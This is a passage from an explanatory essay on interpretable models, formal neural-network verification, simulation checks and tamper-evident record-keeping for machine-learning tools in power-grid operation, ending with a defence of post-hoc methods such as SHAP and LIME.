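The curves can have any shape, and an engineer can print them all and read off what the model would do at any load. In the earlier example, the best-fitting additive model has the same contributions as LIME with equal weights (0.36 for high load, 0.11 for low wind and 0.21 for the outage). The additive model calculates its risk from these contributions, so they describe it exactly, whereas they only approximate the classifier. The drawback is that the additive model puts tonight's risk at 0.70 instead of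 0.80, although it gives the same alarms as the classifier in all eight combinations.

Most of that gap comes from dangers that reinforce one another, which a sum of separate curves can't represent. If the developer adds a term for each pair of inputs, the error falls below 0.01 in every combination. An engineer can still read a pair term as a small table. But 500 inputs form 124,750 pairs, so the developer has to choose a few.

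### Where simple models lose accuracy

The choice of inputs can matter more than the type of model. Suppose a decision tree predicts which way power flows on a line from the voltage angles at its two ends, and all pairs of angles within a certain range are equally likely. The answer depends only on which angle is larger, but each test in the tree can use only one angle. A tree with one test is wrong 25% of the time, and reducing the error to 1% takes 49 tests. If an engineer adds the difference between the angles as an input, a single test is always right.

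The Chinese stability study by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern because its surrogate tree came close to the network's accuracy once it used physically meaningful inputs and was trained to reproduce a simpler network. A fair test of Rudin's claim would instead require training a tree on the true outcomes and comparing it with the most accurate network.

Sometimes the best interpretable model is the set of physical equations that govern the grid. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained neural networks to classify operating points on a 9-node grid as safe or unsafe under the N-1 criterion, using only the output of two generators, one load and one wind farm as inputs. A network with a single layer of 150 neurons (its basic computing units) reached at most 90.7% accuracy, while a more complex one with three layers of 50 did clearly better,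 at 98.3%. But they used the simplified power-flow equations, under which every line limit after every outage is a linear inequality. A program that checks these inequalities is right every time, and an engineer can see which one fails. A black box is worth considering only where such a calculation is too slow, as it is for the full equations on a large grid or for stability after a fault.

Simple models can fail badly when the answer depends on the grid's layout. In the Karlsruhe study of fault ride-through, models without the layout predicted less than two thirds of the variation in stability, while the best graph network predicted nearly all of it. Among the models without the layout, a linear regression did almost as well as a decision-tree model, so missing information probably limited them more than simplicity did. Adding an input such as the share of a node's neighbours that are inverters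 might recover part of the difference, but a layout that changes every day is harder to summarise in a few fixed columns. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems may require a black box, but had not encountered one, including in work on energy reliability. Predicting stability on a changing layout may be such a problem.

An interpretable model serves engineers and regulators best. They can read the whole rule before the company uses it, and after an incident the company can't choose between several explanations of the rule. They still need to check whether the rule is right. For example, the 900 MW threshold may be wrong if the simulated cases left out a new wind farm.

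### How to prove what a network will do

An engineer can also use formal verification to prove properties of the network's outputs without changing the network. The proof holds for every input in a region, such as every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their usual maximum, whereas a test set covers only a finite number of cases.

Suppose a small network estimates the flow on a line from the surplus power at the line's two ends, a and b, each between 0 and 1 (in hundreds of megawatts). The network has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

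The quickest method calculates a range for each part separately. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum is therefore at most 2, but this bound doesn't settle whether the sum can exceed 1.5. The method is too pessimistic because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum together, which is impossible.

The engineer can fix this by splitting the region in two. Where a is at least as large as b, h₂ is zero, and where b is larger, h₁ is zero. In both parts y is at most 1. The two parts cover every possible input, so the property holds.

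Alternatively, the engineer can keep formulas instead of ranges. The straight line (a − b + 1)/2 is never below h₁, and (b − a + 1)/2 is never below h₂. When the engineer adds them, a and b cancel out, which leaves a bound of exactly 1 without any splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a program that calculates linear bounds for a whole region, splits the region if the bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

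Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the older method, mixed-integer programming. For a neuron h = max(0, z), where z lies between l and u, they add a variable r that can only be 0 or 1 and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·r, h ≤ z − l(1 − r)

These conditions force h to equal z when r is 1 and zero when r is 0. An optimisation program can then find the exact worst output in the region. With 150 neurons, there are more than 10⁴⁵ combinations of zeros and ones. The program can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the search still becomes very slow on large networks.

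### What researchers have proved about grid models

On the 9-node grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated how far the inputs could move from a given operating point before the network's classification changed. This took 5.5 seconds on average. They then set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, which cut the time to 0.3 seconds and the accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. The smaller network classified 15 of the 1,174 unsafe test cases as safe, up from 11.

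They proved that this smaller network classifies the grid as safe whenever all four inputs are within the lowest 32.7% of their ranges. The grid itself is always safe only when they are within the lowest 31.7%, so the proof is correct, but the network classifies some unsafe operating points as safe. Verification can establish how a network will classify operating points, but somebody still has to check those classifications against the grid.

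Such a comparison needs a physical model that the verification program can handle. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) notes that grid problems often have to include the network equations, so it first had to convert them into the standard form that verifiers accept. Dynamics are even harder to handle, as *Closing the Loop* (2022) shows. The paper argues that grid models should meet strong verification standards before use, but even with a full model of the North Sea Wind Power Hub, it found the relation between the hub's settings and its stability too complicated for worst-case guarantees over the whole operating range.

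Researchers have gone furthest in verifying neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generation plan within the grid's limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified such networks on grids of 57 to 793 nodes. One of their designs predicts the voltage at every node, and a program can calculate everything else from those voltages. The table shows how far voltages could exceed their limits on the 793-node grid, as a multiple of normal voltage.

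| Training method | Worst of 5,000 test cases | Proven limit for all loads between 60% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| With a penalty for bad worst cases | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A voltage 53 times too high is absurd, and the figure probably reflects loose bounds more than the network's real behaviour. The new training method therefore made the network easier to verify, and perhaps also safer. Even so, 0.35 is far too much for a grid that must stay within about 10% of normal voltage. The penalty also worsened the match at individual loads between the active power implied by the predicted voltages and the actual demand, from 89.5% to 84.9%. Results were better on the 57-node grid, where Giraud and colleagues proved that no line would exceed its limit.

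How large a network verifiers can handle depends on the network's structure and the question asked. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from July 2026. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some questions about it involved changes to only one pixel. The power-flow networks had 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs, and verifiers had about ten minutes per question. The winning program, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions in the main part of the competition (3,164 of 3,373). However, the benchmark's image transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The large pre-trained transformer that Arowolo and colleagues used for stability assessment probably can't be verified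 yet.

Verifiers can themselves be wrong. The fourth-place verifier gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, and the winner gave one. A regulator who relies on a proof should therefore ask for confirmation from a second verifier. Such confirmation may soon be easy to get. Ladner and colleagues report that an AI coding assistant largely built the second-place verifier, which gave no incorrect answers, over two months.

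For a regulator or engineer who has to approve a model, a proven limit is more useful than any number of feature attributions, because it covers cases that nobody has tried. When the proof fails, the verifier may produce a specific input that breaks the rule. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 such inputs to their training data, which made the network more accurate and more robust. A proof would be less useful to control-room operators, because it doesn't explain why an alarm has gone off and doesn't apply when current loads are outside the verified region.

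### Simulating the advice before acting on it

An operator who receives a recommendation mostly wants to know whether it would work under current grid conditions, which a power-flow calculation can show. Developers can also build that calculation into the tool.

Giraud and colleagues also tested this arrangement, using another network to predict only the generators' settings and an ordinary power-flow program to calculate the rest. The result always balances generation and demand, and on the 793-node grid the method is 140 times faster than the conventional optimisation. The network that predicts voltages directly is about 60,000 times faster, but its results don't balance exactly. A balanced result can still overload a line, as some did in the tests on the 300-node grid, so the operator has to check the limits as well. The power-flow program also makes verification harder because the verifier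 can't analyse its repeated approximations, so the researchers could prove limits only for the generators' own output and voltage.

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes another design, in which a final "repair layer" corrects the network's answer. Suppose demand is 820 MW and a network proposes 300 MW from one generator and 500 MW from another. If both generators have 100 MW to spare, a simple repair layer could add 10 MW to each. A regulator then doesn't need to understand the network to know that the plan meets demand. The method also gives guarantees about the quality of its solutions.

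A simulation covers one situation, but an engineer may want to know the worst situation the tool could cause. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that choose which lines to switch off when wildfire is a risk. Calculating this choice exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-node grid, which is too long for a decision operators must make within a day. After the neural network has chosen the lines, a conventional program adjusts the generators so that as few customers as possible lose power.

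The researchers searched for the loads and fire risks that would lead to the largest loss of supply despite this adjustment. For a network with almost 10 million parameters, the search took about 31 seconds. It found a situation in which customers lost 42% more power than in the worst of 100 random cases. On a 24-node grid, the loss was 2.6 times as large. The search can show that a tool is dangerous but can't prove it safe, because it may have missed a worse situation. Chevalier and colleagues also plan to calculate an upper limit on the loss.

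Simulation is much less helpful when a model gives no warning, because there is no proposed action to test. Suppose a classifier screens 9,000 contingencies every five minutes and flags 100, and the company has time to simulate 150. It could simulate all 100 and a random 50 of the rest. If the classifier has wrongly cleared ten contingencies, each run has only about a 5% chance of finding one. But if the same errors persist all day, the company would expect to make about 16 such finds, including repeats, in 288 runs. An engineer would learn about the weakness within hours, though perhaps too late to help the operator on duty.

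### Keeping records and watching the inputs

ERCOT's staff asked for traceability as well as explanation, and a company can provide traceability for any model. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements: logs that reveal tampering, numbered versions of the rules a system follows, documented updates, and clear responsibility for each part. The paper is about AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, so the log must also include every outside program the system used.

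Version control preserves each version of the model and its software, and data lineage records where each input came from and how it was processed. The logging software can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody later changes an entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could send the latest code to its regulator every day, so that it couldn't rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

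Storing the records is not much of an obstacle. A classifier with 500 inputs that rates 9,000 contingencies every five minutes produces about 22 megabytes of numbers a day, or 8 gigabytes a year. A company could easily keep these logs for a decade, although the AI Act requires only six months. Keeping old versions of the software usable is harder. A company should occasionally rerun a case from a year ago to check that it still gets the same output, so that it finds any problem before a court asks.

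Records suit regulators and courts because another expert can test them. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish accounts that merely justify an outcome afterwards from evidence that people can check. A log can show that a model used an old temperature, which a SHAP chart alone can't show. But a complete log doesn't make a bad model's outputs any better, and an engineer still has to find out why they were wrong. A customer who lost power may not be able to use the log at all.

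The same data can give a warning at the time. Checking each input against its training range misses unusual combinations, but a program can measure those directly. For two related inputs, a common measure of distance from the training data is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the inputs' distances from their averages in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Let a stand for load and b for how cold it is, with a correlation of 0.9. On a cold evening with high load, a and b might both be 1.5, which gives a distance of 1.5. On a mild evening with the same load, b is −1.5 and the distance is 6.7. Each value is ordinary by itself, so a range check would pass both evenings. In the January example, this measure might have caught the outdated temperature, because the previous day's demand was already high.

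Like Stewart and colleagues, Al-Refai and colleagues want a safe fallback for such cases. They also suggest an indicator that shows operators whether the system's state is normal, degraded, abnormal or unsafe. An operator in a hurry can use this indicator more easily than a list of contributions. But an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output, and a model can be wrong on a familiar one. Engineers would have to set the threshold carefully, because operators will ignore a warning that appears every evening.

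### The reply from those who defend post-hoc methods

These alternatives mostly help a company that is still choosing or building its model. Many utilities already use a vendor's black box, and replacing it would mean new training data, new tests and perhaps a new contract. SHAP and LIME only require running the model, so an engineer could start using them right away.

Defenders also have some evidence that the methods recover real physics. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for power systems*, Ahmad, Hamilton and colleagues trained models made of decision trees to predict the line flows on a 9-node grid from the output of two generators. They calculated SHAP values for 1,001 cases and measured how these changed with each generator's output. For one line, an extra megawatt from the first generator changes the flow by −0.3613 MW and an extra megawatt from the second by −0.6152 MW. The SHAP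 values gave −0.3613 and −0.6151.

Ahmad and colleagues chose an easy case, because in the simplified power-flow equations the flow is a weighted sum of the generators' outputs. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Its slope is the weight wᵢ, which for this grid is the physical sensitivity. They acknowledge that the exact result holds only for linear models. Rudin could fairly answer that an engineer who knew the relation was linear would have fitted the weights directly, without needing SHAP.

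The result is more useful for testing a model somebody else built. If the physical sensitivity is −0.36 and the SHAP values from a vendor's model imply −0.10, the model responds too weakly to that generator. The engineer can confirm this by changing the generator's output and running the model again, and can then ask the vendor to correct it. *Review on Interpretable Machine Learning in Smart Grid* also recommends post-hoc analysis to check whether a model is reliable, but warns that the explanation only approximates the model and may not match how it made a prediction. It calls on researchers to build physical knowledge and interpretability into the models themselves.

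Rudin correctly objects that an engineer who uses an explanation has two models to troubleshoot, but how much this matters depends on who uses the explanation. An engineer may lose only an afternoon to a misleading attribution, because the engineer can test what it suggests before changing anything. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overload may have no time for such a test.

The two approaches can also work together. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out how accurate a model could be on a given problem. An engineer could train a neural network, use SHAP to find the inputs it depends on, and build a decision tree from those inputs and the physical quantities behind them. If the tree catches as many of the dangerous cases as the network does, the company can replace the network with it. If the tree misses more of them, the company can show a regulator how much accuracy it would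 lose by switching.
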